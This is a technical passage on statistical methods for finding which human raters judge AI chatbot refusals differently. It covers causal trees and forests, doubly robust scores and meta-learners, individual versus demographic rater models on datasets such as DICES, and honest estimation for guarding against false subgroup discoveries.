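Athey and Imbens require that the treatment does not affect the moderators. A rater's age and a prompt's topic meet this condition, but the length of the response does not. Refusals tend to be short, so a tree that split on length would partly be splitting on refusal.

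The 2026 paper *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes collecting suitable data by having two language models answer the same prompt and randomly choosing which answer a person sees and rates. The analyst keeps the rating, along with the features of both answers, the person and the prompt. If the draw is fair and exactly one answer is a refusal, the rater has an even chance of seeing it, whatever the prompt is about. The two answers may still differ in other ways, such as tone and accuracy.

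### How a causal tree chooses a split

A causal tree starts with all the ratings in one group and divides them in two. The algorithm goes through every candidate feature and every possible cut, such as raters under 45 against everyone else. On each side of the cut, it estimates the refusal effect as the average rating of refusals minus the average rating of answers. It then keeps the cut with the highest score. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, give the score as

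score = (n₁/n) · (n₂/n) · (effect₁ − effect₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings on the two sides and n is their total. With invented effects, three candidate splits might compare as follows:

| Split | Shares | Refusal effects | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users against others | 60% and 40% | −0.30 and −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.015 |
| Women against men | 50% and 50% | −0.25 and −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.0025 |
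| Raters over 75 against others | 2% and 98% | +0.68 and −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.90² = 0.016 |

A split's score is the variance in the refusal effect that it accounts for. Chatbot use scores six times as high as gender. The split at age 75 scores slightly higher than chatbot use, but it depends on very few people. In a sample of 200 raters who each judge one response, four would be over 75, and two of those four would have seen a refusal.

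Chance alone produces positive scores. If half of those 200 raters see a refusal and verdicts are close to evenly divided, a split unrelated to the effect scores about 0.005 on average. This average is the same for lopsided and even splits, because a small group's smaller share of the raters exactly offsets its noisier estimate. The gender split in the table therefore scores below the average for an unrelated split. With 2,000 raters, that average falls to 0.0005, and both the gender and chatbot-use splits exceed it.

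However, the algorithm picks the best of many cuts, which favors cuts near the ends of a scale. Moving an age boundary from 44 to 45 hardly changes the average on either side, so the two cuts get nearly the same score. Moving it from 78 to 79 can change half the members of the small group, so the scores of such cuts are almost independent, and one of them is more likely to be extreme by chance. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) prove in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* that this can make a tree very inaccurate for some people, even when researchers assign the treatment at random and it affects everyone equally. The largest error across all kinds of people can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, and honest estimation does not fix this. The average error can still be small, so a tree may look accurate overall while its estimates for a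 small group are far off. Setting a minimum group size reduces the noise but can hide real differences when effects vary within a group.

Athey and Imbens' original splitting rule can also favor a feature that predicts the outcome but not the treatment effect, as Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026) show in *Significance-First Splitting*. With ratings, the rule could separate strict raters from lenient ones even if refusals affect both groups equally. Their alternative fits the interaction regression from the first section at every candidate cut, replacing the rater's group with the side of the cut. It keeps the cut whose interaction has the largest squared t-statistic, where the t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. The tree therefore automates a search over interactions that an analyst could have named. On three marketing datasets, however, the new rule only matched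 existing methods.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics*, question whether finding the group with the largest effect requires a special rule. They assume the population divides into blocks, and that within each block the recorded features make no further difference to the outcome, with or without the treatment. Under that assumption, an ordinary tree that predicts outcomes can recover the blocks, and the analyst can measure the effect in each. On simulated and partly simulated data, this approach identified the most affected group more accurately than methods designed for the task. It could work less well on ratings, because many traits may predict how strict a rater is, and an ordinary tree could use most of its splits on those traits.

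After the first cut, the algorithm repeats the search on each side. It might divide raters by chatbot use and then, among heavy users only, divide prompts by topic, which gives a three-way combination that the analyst didn't have to specify. But it considers only one cut at a time. Suppose that refusals lower satisfaction by 30 points among young conservatives and older liberals but have no effect among older conservatives and young liberals, and that all four groups are the same size. Dividing by age gives an average drop of 15 points on both sides, and so does dividing by politics. Both cuts therefore score zero, and the algorithm would choose one of them, and so find the pattern, only by chance. An analyst who suspected this combination could estimate it with a single interaction term.

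### From one tree to a forest

A single tree gives everyone in a final group, or leaf, the same estimated effect. The estimate changes abruptly at each boundary, and a slightly different sample might produce different boundaries. A causal forest grows many trees, each on a random part of the data, and considers only a random selection of features at each cut. Some trees therefore make their first cut on a feature that would not otherwise have been chosen, which gives the forest a better chance of finding a pattern like the one in age and politics.

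To estimate the effect for one kind of rater and prompt, the forest gives more weight to ratings that often fall in the same leaf:

αᵢ(x) = average over trees of (1 / leaf size if rating i shares a leaf with x, otherwise 0)

Suppose a forest has three trees, and the leaves that contain a 60-year-old rater with a medical question hold 4, 5 and 2 ratings. Another rating that is in the first and third of these leaves but not the second gets a weight of (1/4 + 0 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.25. The forest then uses these weights to compare refusals with answers. Because the leaf boundaries vary from tree to tree, the estimates can follow a gradual curve as well as a jump.

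Athey and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such estimates converge on the true effects and have errors that follow a bell curve in large samples. One condition is that every split leaves at least a fixed fraction of the ratings on each side. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that the standard splitting rule can violate this condition, so the proof covers only trees constrained to meet it.

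### Removing predictable variation first

In ordinary chatbot data, models refuse some prompts more often than others. The figures below, again invented, describe a dataset with equal numbers of prompts about weapons and cooking.

| Prompt | Share refused | Satisfactory if answered | Satisfactory if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Cooking | 20% | 90% | 80% |

A refusal lowers satisfaction by 10 points for both kinds of prompt. But across the dataset, raters are satisfied with 80% of answers and 40% of refusals. This raw comparison gives an effect of 40 points because most refusals respond to weapons prompts, where ratings are low whether the model answers or refuses.

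Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, explain how causal forests deal with this. Two preliminary forests make predictions from the recorded features. One predicts the outcome, m̂(x), and the other predicts the chance of treatment, ê(x), which statisticians call the propensity score. The prediction for each rating comes only from trees that did not train on it. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves residuals, and the causal forest estimates the effect from those:

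τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)·(Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)·(Wᵢ − êᵢ) / Σ αᵢ(x)·(Wᵢ − êᵢ)²

For weapons prompts, the chance of refusal is 0.8, so the expected outcome is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32. The products in the numerator average −0.016 and the squares in the denominator average 0.16, so the estimated effect is −0.10, which matches the true effect of 0.30 − 0.40. The estimate for cooking prompts is also −0.10.

This step also removes differences in strictness that recorded traits can predict, as the coefficient b does in the regressions. It cannot remove the influence of anything unrecorded. If researchers assign refusals at random, they know the true probability of a refusal and can use it in place of ê.

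### Doubly robust scores

The forest's estimates can be wrong, and analysts often want an average effect for a whole group instead of one for each kind of rater. Athey and Wager calculate such averages from a score for each observation:

Γ = τ̂ + (W − ê) / (ê(1 − ê)) · [Y − m̂ − (W − ê)·τ̂]

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. Suppose a rater is satisfied with a refusal of a weapons prompt. The predicted outcome is 0.30, so the difference is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The multiplier is 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25, and the score is −0.10 + 0.875, or about 0.78. If the rater had been satisfied with an answer instead, the predicted outcome would be 0.40, the multiplier −5, and the score −3.10. The multiplier is larger in absolute value for answers because only a fifth of weapons prompts get one, so each answer represents more of the missing cases.

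The average score in a group estimates the group's effect, although a single score is almost uninformative about that rater. Statisticians call the scores doubly robust because this average is approximately right in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are accurate. As a compromise between searching for interactions and naming them in advance, an analyst can use forests for the complicated predictions, then compare the average scores of two groups chosen beforehand, such as younger and older raters. The difference between those averages estimates the interaction in percentage points.

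### Learners built from any prediction model

Other methods can use almost any prediction model. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these methods, which would work on ratings as follows.

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| S-learner | Train one model on all ratings, with refusal as one of the inputs. Compare its predictions with refusal switched on and off. |
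| T-learner | Train one model on refusals and another on answers. Subtract their predictions. |
| X-learner | Train the same two models, and use each to fill in the ratings that raters would have given in the other case. Model the resulting differences and average the two sets of estimates. |
| DR-learner | Calculate a doubly robust score for each rating and train a model to predict the scores. |

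With a T-learner, errors in the two models can look like a heterogeneous effect. An S-learner can miss a real one, because its estimated effect is zero for everyone if the model leaves out the treatment as a weak input.

Research on raters has already produced something close to an S-learner. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) trained a model to predict an individual's rating from the text and information about the rater, and adding either demographics or survey answers improved the predictions by 10%. This improvement does not show that raters respond differently to any particular feature of the text. An analyst could estimate such differences by adding or removing a feature in the texts and comparing how much the model's predictions change for different raters.

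### Bayesian causal forests

Bayesian causal forests keep the outcome and the treatment effect in separate parts of one model. Li, Harhay and colleagues describe a multilevel version for trials in which patients belong to clusters. With raters as the clusters, it becomes

y_ij = μ(x_ij) + τ(x_ij)·W_ij + b_i + e_ij

Here μ predicts rater i's judgment of item j without a refusal, τ is the refusal effect, and b_i is a random intercept, like u_i in the multilevel model. Both μ and τ are sums of many small trees. The prior shrinks the trees in τ more strongly than those in μ, so the estimated effect varies between raters only if the data clearly support it. This resembles partial pooling, except that the analyst does not have to specify the groups.

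The result combines the two approaches by replacing the named interactions with trees and keeping each rater's baseline. Most rating data need more than a random intercept for raters, because items need baselines too and raters may need their own slopes. Li, Harhay and colleagues describe two related packages, mxbart and stan4bart, that come closer to meeting these needs. Both combine a sum of trees with random effects, and mxbart allows random slopes as well as intercepts. Neither package separates μ from τ, so the analyst estimates the effect by comparing predictions with the treatment switched on and off, as in an S-learner.

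### Trees with a preference model in each leaf

Strobl and colleagues' trees are more natural for pairwise choices. Each leaf holds a Bradley-Terry model with its own scores, so the algorithm looks for groups who rank the options differently. It has four steps:

1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone in the current group.
2. Test whether the scores are stable across each recorded rater feature.
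3. If they are not, split on the feature with the strongest evidence of instability, at the boundary that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each new group until no test is significant or the group is too small.

To test whether preferences change with age, the algorithm measures how each rater's choices depart from the common model, sorts the raters by age and keeps a running total of the departures. If preferences are the same at every age, the total fluctuates around zero. If they change at some age, the total moves steadily away from zero and turns back near that age.

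In the television study, each rater judged all 15 pairs of six finalists. Age gave the strongest evidence of instability in the full sample (p = 0.0008), followed by whether the person had watched the season regularly (p = 0.007) and gender (p = 0.02). The algorithm first split the raters at age 52. It then separated 35 regular viewers from the other younger raters and divided the remaining younger raters into 71 men and 56 women. The regular viewers clearly preferred the contestant who had come third, while the 30 raters over 52 put the runner-up last. Because the older group is so small, the exact boundary of 52 is less certain than the finding that preferences changed with age.

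The same procedure could divide raters by how they rank language models, without the age bands that Petrova and colleagues used. But their 28 models make 378 pairs, far more than one person could judge, so each rater would contribute much less information than in the television study. The method is still used occasionally. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) calls it a niche alternative and applies it to datasets instead of raters. Among datasets that did not record the order of users' actions, the ranking of recommendation algorithms depended mostly on the numbers of users and interactions.

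A leaf could also contain a regression with rater and item baselines. The simplest design would estimate one set of baselines from all the ratings and let only the feature effect vary between leaves, so a strict rater would be treated as equally strict in every leaf. Mixed-effects random forests, which Li, Harhay and colleagues also cover, combine trees and random effects by alternating between the two until the estimates stabilize.

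### What variable importance measures

Software for forests usually reports the importance of each feature. One common measure is how often the trees split on it, and Hadjipantelis and colleagues' software records both this count and the average strength of the splits. A high count does not show that the feature moderates the effect. Even if refusals affected everyone equally, the trees could still split on some features, and the one with the most splits would still rank first.

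Features with many values also have an advantage. Age in years has dozens of possible boundaries, while a feature with two values has one, so age has more chances to get a high score by luck. Hadjipantelis and colleagues' software has an option that reduces this bias by testing each feature once to choose one, then looking for the boundary. Even without the bias, a count does not show the direction, size or uncertainty of a difference.

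Split counts can still help narrow a search. Athey and Wager trained a pilot forest on all the features, then a final forest on only those the pilot had split on reasonably often. An analyst can estimate how much the effect differs between groups by comparing their average doubly robust scores.

Correlated rater features make importance harder to interpret. Suppose the refusal effect depends only on chatbot use and is −0.30 for heavy users and −0.05 for others. Half the raters are under 40, and 90% of these younger raters are heavy users, compared with 10% of older ones. A split on chatbot use scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0156. The average effects are −0.275 for younger raters and −0.075 for older ones, so a split on age scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.010, almost two-thirds as much, even though age has no influence on the effect. Trees that cannot consider chatbot use at some step will often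 split on age, and noise will sometimes give age the higher score even when both are available. If chatbot use were not measured, most of its importance would be attributed to age.

A second forest grown on different raters may rank the two features in the opposite order. A multilevel model with both interactions would also separate them poorly, but its wide intervals would show the problem.

Causal forests usually estimate effects as differences in percentage points, while logistic models estimate them in log-odds. A forest could therefore find different effects in two groups where a logistic model finds no interaction, and both results could be correct.

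### Evidence from other fields

No published study appears to have used a causal tree or forest to find which raters respond differently to a feature of an AI's output. The comparison between searching for interactions and naming them in advance therefore relies on evidence from other fields.

The closest applications measure how AI-written material affects people, not how people judge it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalized AI counterfactuals make distant policy risks feel close. Its exploratory causal forests included age, ideology and attitudes to AI among the moderators. In an analysis of 644 people on science funding, a one-standard-deviation difference in AI attitudes changed the estimated effect by 0.09 (interval −0.08 to 0.26). *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used a causal forest that handles several treatments at once to study messages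 encouraging people to save water and energy.

Heterogeneous effects are hard to confirm even in larger studies. Athey and Wager analyzed data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, simulated from a real experiment that taught students that intelligence can grow. The estimated effects varied visibly from student to student, but neither of two tests found significant heterogeneity once the analysis allowed for similarities among students in the same school. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) used multilevel models in simulations based on the same experiment, with subgroups as small as 1.3% of the population.

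The most discouraging result comes from medicine. Chen and colleagues applied 17 methods, including causal forests and Bayesian causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. The methods separated patients who seemed to benefit from those who seemed not to, but this separation did not hold in patients left out of the training data. This may be because aspirin's effect hardly depends on the recorded features. One of the less flexible methods, a T-learner made from two logistic regressions, also failed. It amounts to a single regression in which aspirin interacts with every patient feature. More complex models such as causal forests separated patients more sharply in the training data but did no better on new patients.

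By comparison, the DICES panel has 104 raters. A search over content is similarly limited by the number of items, because content features vary only between items, however many people rate each one. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) ran into this problem when it gave causal forests numerical summaries of texts about the places where experiments were run. Some of the experiments covered only 34 to 40 places. The forests used four numbers per text, and increasing this to 16, 64 or 128 never improved the results in pilot runs, because the trees wasted splits on noise. PluriHarms has 64 features for each prompt but only 150 prompts.

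## The case for modeling individuals rather than groups

Causal forests and models with chosen interactions both describe raters by their recorded traits. Some researchers object that people who share a trait often disagree about as much as people picked at random. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on when language models can replace human raters, divides the DICES panel into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. If shared traits produced shared judgments, agreement would be clearly higher within these groups than across the whole panel. The paper's agreement score is 0.20 for the whole panel and ranges from 0.14 to 0.25 within the groups.

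Raters also differ for reasons that no list of traits would include. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a separate model to each DICES rater's verdicts to infer the rule that person seems to follow. Some raters appear to have judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Someone who makes this mistake will call a polite refusal unsafe because the user's request was vile.

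The objection is strongest against demographic traits. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. A survey can record moral values too, but a developer who has someone's past ratings may not need a survey. A multilevel model can estimate that person's rating habits through a random intercept and random slopes, and a neural network can do something similar by learning a set of numbers for each rater.

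### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual does from what a group does on average. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that even if White raters are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, it doesn't follow that any particular White rater will.

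Suppose two groups of 1,000 raters score a response for harm from 0 to 100. Group A averages 50 and group B averages 56, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The 6-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Yet 38% of group A score the response above group B's average. Guessing each rater's score from their group's average rather than the overall average reduces the typical error only from 20.2 points to 20.0.

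The gap would have to be much larger before the group said much about a person:

| Gap between averages | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of B scores higher than a random member of A | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 88% | 58% | 2% |
| 20 points | 62% | 76% | 20% |
| 40 points | 32% | 92% | 50% |

Raters of the same race often disagreed even about the lynching tree conversation, which Homan and colleagues picked as an illustration. Of the 48 Black and White raters, 25 called it unsafe, so guessing that everyone did would be right 52% of the time. Guessing that only the Black raters did would be right for 32 of the 48, or 67%. If the observed shares were the true rates, two people drawn from all 48 would disagree about whether it was unsafe 50% of the time, and two people of the same race would disagree 44% of the time on average. Race therefore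 accounts for only 6 of the 50 percentage points.

Some of the other 44 points may be inconsistency instead of a stable difference between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to separate the two if some raters judge the same item twice. Score each verdict as +1 or −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their average verdict on that item. Then

P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

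If the DICES raters changed their own verdicts 25% of the time, as raters did in the language tasks that Xu and Jurgens cite, 25 of the 50 points would reflect stable differences between people. Race would account for 6 of those, and the other 19 would be differences between people of the same race. This is only an illustration, because the 25% comes from other tasks, but it shows how much more a model of individuals could learn than a model of groups.

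### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether adding group membership improves a model that already represents each rater. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 people in the United States gave to social media comments, about 22 ratings per person. In their baseline model, a shared language model called RoBERTa processes the comment, and a separate final layer for each rater predicts that person's rating.

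They then added a layer for each group between the shared model and the individual layers. For instance, all women share one layer, and all men share another. They built separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. Because a bigger model might do better for reasons unrelated to the groups, they also trained a version that assigned raters to groups at random while keeping the group sizes similar.

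The scores below are macro F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy for each label and weights the toxic and non-toxic labels equally. A perfect score is 100.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Nonbinary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

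None of the differences was statistically significant for any group. Adding age groups seems to improve the score for the youngest raters by a point, but the shuffled version is useful here because it shows that random groups improve it just as much.

The experiment has a limited scope because every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so their individual layers could already reflect any habits they shared with their group. Similarly, Maurer and colleagues found that the effects of rater traits disappeared once each rater had an intercept. Neither result shows that traits are useless for predicting how a new rater will judge, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues accept that group membership can help as a starting guess. They also expect groups to matter more when the content concerns those groups, citing evidence that LGBTQ raters, for example, tend to find homophobic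 comments more toxic than other raters do.

### What a rater's identity adds

The follow-up study did test strangers. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. One was the DICES panel, and the others covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict each rating from one of four inputs:

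- the text alone
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater
- the text with both the traits and the ID

They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points. When the test set contained new texts but raters from the training data, adding the raters' traits improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the raters' IDs improved them much more, and adding traits to the IDs made no substantial difference. When the test set contained only raters who weren't in the training data, the gain from traits was negligible.

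If traits help with familiar raters but not with new ones, the model may be using them to identify individual raters. If a panel contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those four traits identify her as surely as an ID would. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues checked for this by comparing raters whose combination of traits was unique with raters whose combination was common. The improvement came mainly from the unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the common ones.

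An ID is useful because it lets the model use a person's other ratings. Each rater contributed about 350 ratings in DICES and between 41 and 50 in the other datasets. Even one rating can reveal more about a person's strictness than demographics, which explained only about 5% of the variance between raters in the safety datasets discussed earlier. Given the rater variation and cut-points that Homan and colleagues estimated, a single verdict on a typical conversation would explain about 21% of that variance if we already knew how alarming the conversation was.

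For the half of the texts where raters disagreed most, models with rater IDs came closest to the actual spread of ratings, so modeling individuals doesn't have to hide disagreement between groups.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues note a conflicting result in *When the Majority is Wrong*, where adding rater IDs to the text made predictions worse and adding demographics improved them. Their own model's failure to predict raters outside its training data could also reflect the limits of what an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from a few hundred raters. DICES has only 104 raters to divide between training and testing, which is very few for learning how race changes reactions to each kind of content. The comparison also averages over all the texts, so a strong reaction by one group to a few of them would hardly change the score.

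### Models that gain from demographic structure

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) suggest that earlier models failed partly because they used a single network for all groups. Their alternative, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, which is a set of small networks with a selector that chooses two or three of them for each rating. The selector bases its choice on the text and the rater's identity and demographics, so different experts can specialize in different groups.

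Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other methods, including a text-only model, a fine-tuned Llama model with demographics, and a model with rater identities but no demographics. On a large toxicity dataset, DEM-MoE had the smallest error for every demographic group. It also did well on ratings of offensiveness and of how doctors talk to patients. The Llama model did best on DICES, which is the only dataset of the five that deals with AI behavior. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between demographics and ratings in DICES.

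Most of the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data. The overlap was 85% for DICES and about 90% for three of the other datasets, but only 40% for toxicity. For new raters, Xu and colleagues found that DEM-MoE did at least as well as the three methods they compared it with. But they averaged the predictions for each item before scoring them, so this does not show how well the model predicts one new person's ratings. They also did not report a version with shuffled demographics, so the gains could come from having several experts rather than from what those experts learned about groups.

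*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) compares DiADEM, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait, with other neural networks and with language models prompted to act as judges. DiADEM substantially outperformed them on DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offense. On DICES, its predictions of how much raters would disagree about each item had a correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement. Race and age received the largest weights in both datasets. The abstract does not report results for raters who were absent from the training data.

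A correlation of 0.75 across items is impressive, but a model could achieve it without any information about who disagrees. Some conversations divide people of every kind, and a model that identified those conversations from the text alone could predict the amount of disagreement well. Showing that demographics help would require evidence that the same network does worse without them.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model groups without using individual identities at all. Their framework, SAJ-MTL, represents both the rater's race and the racial group that a comment is about, so it can learn that Black raters react differently to comments about Black people. This is an interaction between a rater feature and a content feature. They tested it on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus:

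| Model | Macro F1 | Gap in recall between groups |
|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL, separate labels from people in the same group | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| SAJ-MTL, one label per group | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Rater's group added to the text | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Only the group that the comment is about | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model catches, and the gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest recall. SAJ-MTL has much higher recall and a much smaller gap. But neither competing method uses rater identities, and there is no version with shuffled groups, so the results do not show whether groups add anything to a model of individuals. Gupta and colleagues also give no separate result for raters absent from training. However, four racial labels spread across thousands of raters do little to identify individuals, so the model's gains are harder to attribute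 to labels acting as hidden rater IDs than gains from detailed demographic profiles are.

Demographic information can also improve predictions without revealing a difference between groups. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) separates a model's estimate of how the whole crowd would respond from its estimate of how one rater departs from the crowd. Adding demographics improved the estimate for the crowd. In one example, a Canadian rater disagreed with the majority about a post targeting Canadians. The model did not capture this disagreement when it was only given the rater's profile, but did when asked to reason about the profile. However, such reasoning sometimes relied on stereotypes, such as that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive language.

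### Prediction and explanation

The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A group difference can be too small to predict individuals and still affect many people. In the earlier example, where group explained 2% of the variance, suppose that a score above 80 means the rater finds the response seriously harmful. Then 6.7% of group A and 11.5% of group B would find it seriously harmful, or 67,000 and 115,000 people if each group had a million users. A developer who ignored the difference because it predicts individuals poorly would miss the additional 48,000 people in group B.

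*AltRA-Test* finds something similar in DICES, even though raters in the same group agree with each other barely more than they agree with other raters. Four language models matched human raters well enough to pass when compared with the whole panel. Only one passed in all 13 groups, and two failed only among Latine raters. The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests makes a chance failure more likely, so they need confirmation with more raters. But a test of the whole panel could not have found them, and a model of individuals would reveal them only if someone compared its predictions by group.

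Good predictions also do not explain why people disagree. A network might predict an older rater's verdicts accurately because older people dislike refusals, or because this particular rater is strict. Distinguishing the two requires estimating the refusal effect in each age group.

DiADEM's importance weights, like a forest's split counts, do not show the direction or size of a difference. Comparing the weights with each other can also mislead. If a network multiplies each weight by another learned quantity, doubling the weight and halving that quantity leaves every prediction the same. The weights are then comparable only if the model constrains one of the two.

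Shetty and colleagues found that race and age were the most influential traits in DICES, while Xu and colleagues found that demographics were only weakly related to the ratings in the same dataset. Both can be right, because the weights behind the first finding only rank traits against each other. If the same people appear in training and testing, a trait can also get a large weight because it helps the network identify individual raters. The DICES panel originally had 123 raters and 48 combinations of traits, or fewer than three people per combination on average. Race may identify people better than gender does because it has more categories.

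### A comparison that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence so far comes from *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026), which tested hate speech models on raters and comments that were both absent from the training data. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a rating of "hateful" than to a rating of "not hateful", so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. Adding demographics in standard ways changed the AUC of the trained models by between −0.11 and +0.60 points. The paper's own method, which uses demographics mainly when the model's prediction from the text is uncertain, raised AUC by 0.16 points with one language model and 0.32 with another.

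These gains are tiny on average, but they vary. Cai and Zafarani divided the data at random in 1,400 ways and found that demographics helped most when raters mostly agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. In one division of this kind, real demographics raised the AUC of a suitable model from 64.73 to 66.01, while shuffled demographics lowered it to 64.54. Larger training sets also tended to produce larger gains. Group membership therefore seems to provide some information about strangers, but mainly on contested comments, and models need a lot of data to learn it.

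What is still missing is a direct comparison with a few ratings from the new person. Researchers could train the same model on the same items and compare five versions on people it has never encountered:

| Information about the new rater | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | How well the text alone predicts the rating |
| Real traits | Whether traits help with strangers |
| Shuffled traits | Whether a gain comes from the traits or from a larger model |
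| A few of the person's own ratings | How quickly individual information overtakes traits |
| Real traits and a few ratings | Whether traits still add anything once the model knows the person |

The number of earlier ratings should vary from one to perhaps fifty. If real traits predict ratings no better than shuffled ones, even on content that concerns the groups, developers have little reason to use them to predict individuals. If real traits help at first but stop helping after three ratings, they are mainly useful for people whose ratings the developer doesn't have. If they still help after fifty, the third view is wrong about that kind of content.

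The same experiment should score group averages separately, because a model could predict individuals badly and still estimate correctly that one group finds a type of response more harmful than another group does. The experiment would also need far more people than DICES has. Holding out a fifth of that panel would leave about 21 raters for testing, only four or five of them Black.

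## False discoveries: shrinkage, honest estimation and replication

When researchers search many groups of raters for the most unusual one, the group they find looks unusual partly by luck. This happens whether they fit a causal tree, test a long list of interactions, or try one comparison after another until they find a difference.

### Why the winning group looks too different

Suppose that 400 people each judge one response, and half of the responses are refusals. The analyst has 40 yes-or-no facts about each rater. Each fact divides the raters in half and is unrelated to the other facts and to how people react to refusals. For each fact, the analyst estimates the gap between the two groups' refusal effects. If verdicts are close to evenly divided, each gap estimated from a random half of the data (200 raters) has a standard error of 2/√200, or about 0.14.

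All 40 true gaps are zero, but the largest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The largest apparent gap therefore averages 2.16 × 0.14, or about 0.30 (30 percentage points). A typical 95% interval around it would run from 0.03 to 0.57, and it would exclude zero in 64% of such searches. Among the other 200 raters, the same group's gap averages zero, because the luck that made it the largest does not carry over to new people.

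The largest gap would average 0.22 with 10 candidates and 0.45 with 1,000. A causal tree compares so many cuts that nobody can say how many candidates it has considered. Many of the candidates overlap heavily, so their effective number is smaller than the raw count.

Real differences get exaggerated too. Suppose that one of the 40 gaps is truly 0.30 and the rest are zero. In half of the data, the real gap has the largest estimate about half the time. When it does, its estimate averages 0.40, because it is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, point out that cross-fitting, which predicts each person's effect with a model trained on other people, does not remove it. The exaggeration comes from picking the largest estimate,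 even when each estimate was produced carefully.

### Honest estimation, step by step

Athey and Imbens' remedy is to choose the groups with one part of the data and measure them with another. Hadjipantelis and colleagues describe a version that would work on ratings as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves, with different people in each.
2. Grow a tree on the first half.
3. Remove the splits that do not improve the tree in cross-validation, still using only the first half.
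4. Fix the boundaries and sort the raters in the second half into the leaves.
5. Estimate the refusal effect in each leaf, using only the second half.

The standard error in a leaf is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and n₁ are the standard deviation and number of ratings for refusals, and s₀ and n₀ are the same for answers. This is the usual formula for a group chosen in advance, and it applies here because the second half of the data didn't influence the boundaries.

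In simulations, the intervals contain the true effect roughly as often as they should. Hadjipantelis and colleagues ran 200 simulations on each of three designs, and their 90% intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time. In *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026) ran causal trees on six simulated designs with 1,000 observations each. The 95% intervals contained the true effect between 91% and 94% of the time.

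Splitting the raters into a search half and a confirmation half reduces power. In the example with one true gap of 0.30, a search of all 400 raters would rank the right group first 78% of the time, compared with about half the time for a search of 200. Even when the smaller search finds the right group, the other 200 raters confirm it with a significant result only 56% of the time.

| Approach | Chance of finding and confirming a true gap of 0.30 |
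|---|---|
| Name the interaction in advance and test it on all 400 raters | 85% |
| Test all 40 on all 400 raters, dividing the 5% threshold by 40 | 41% |
| Search 200 raters and confirm the winner in the other 200 | 28% |

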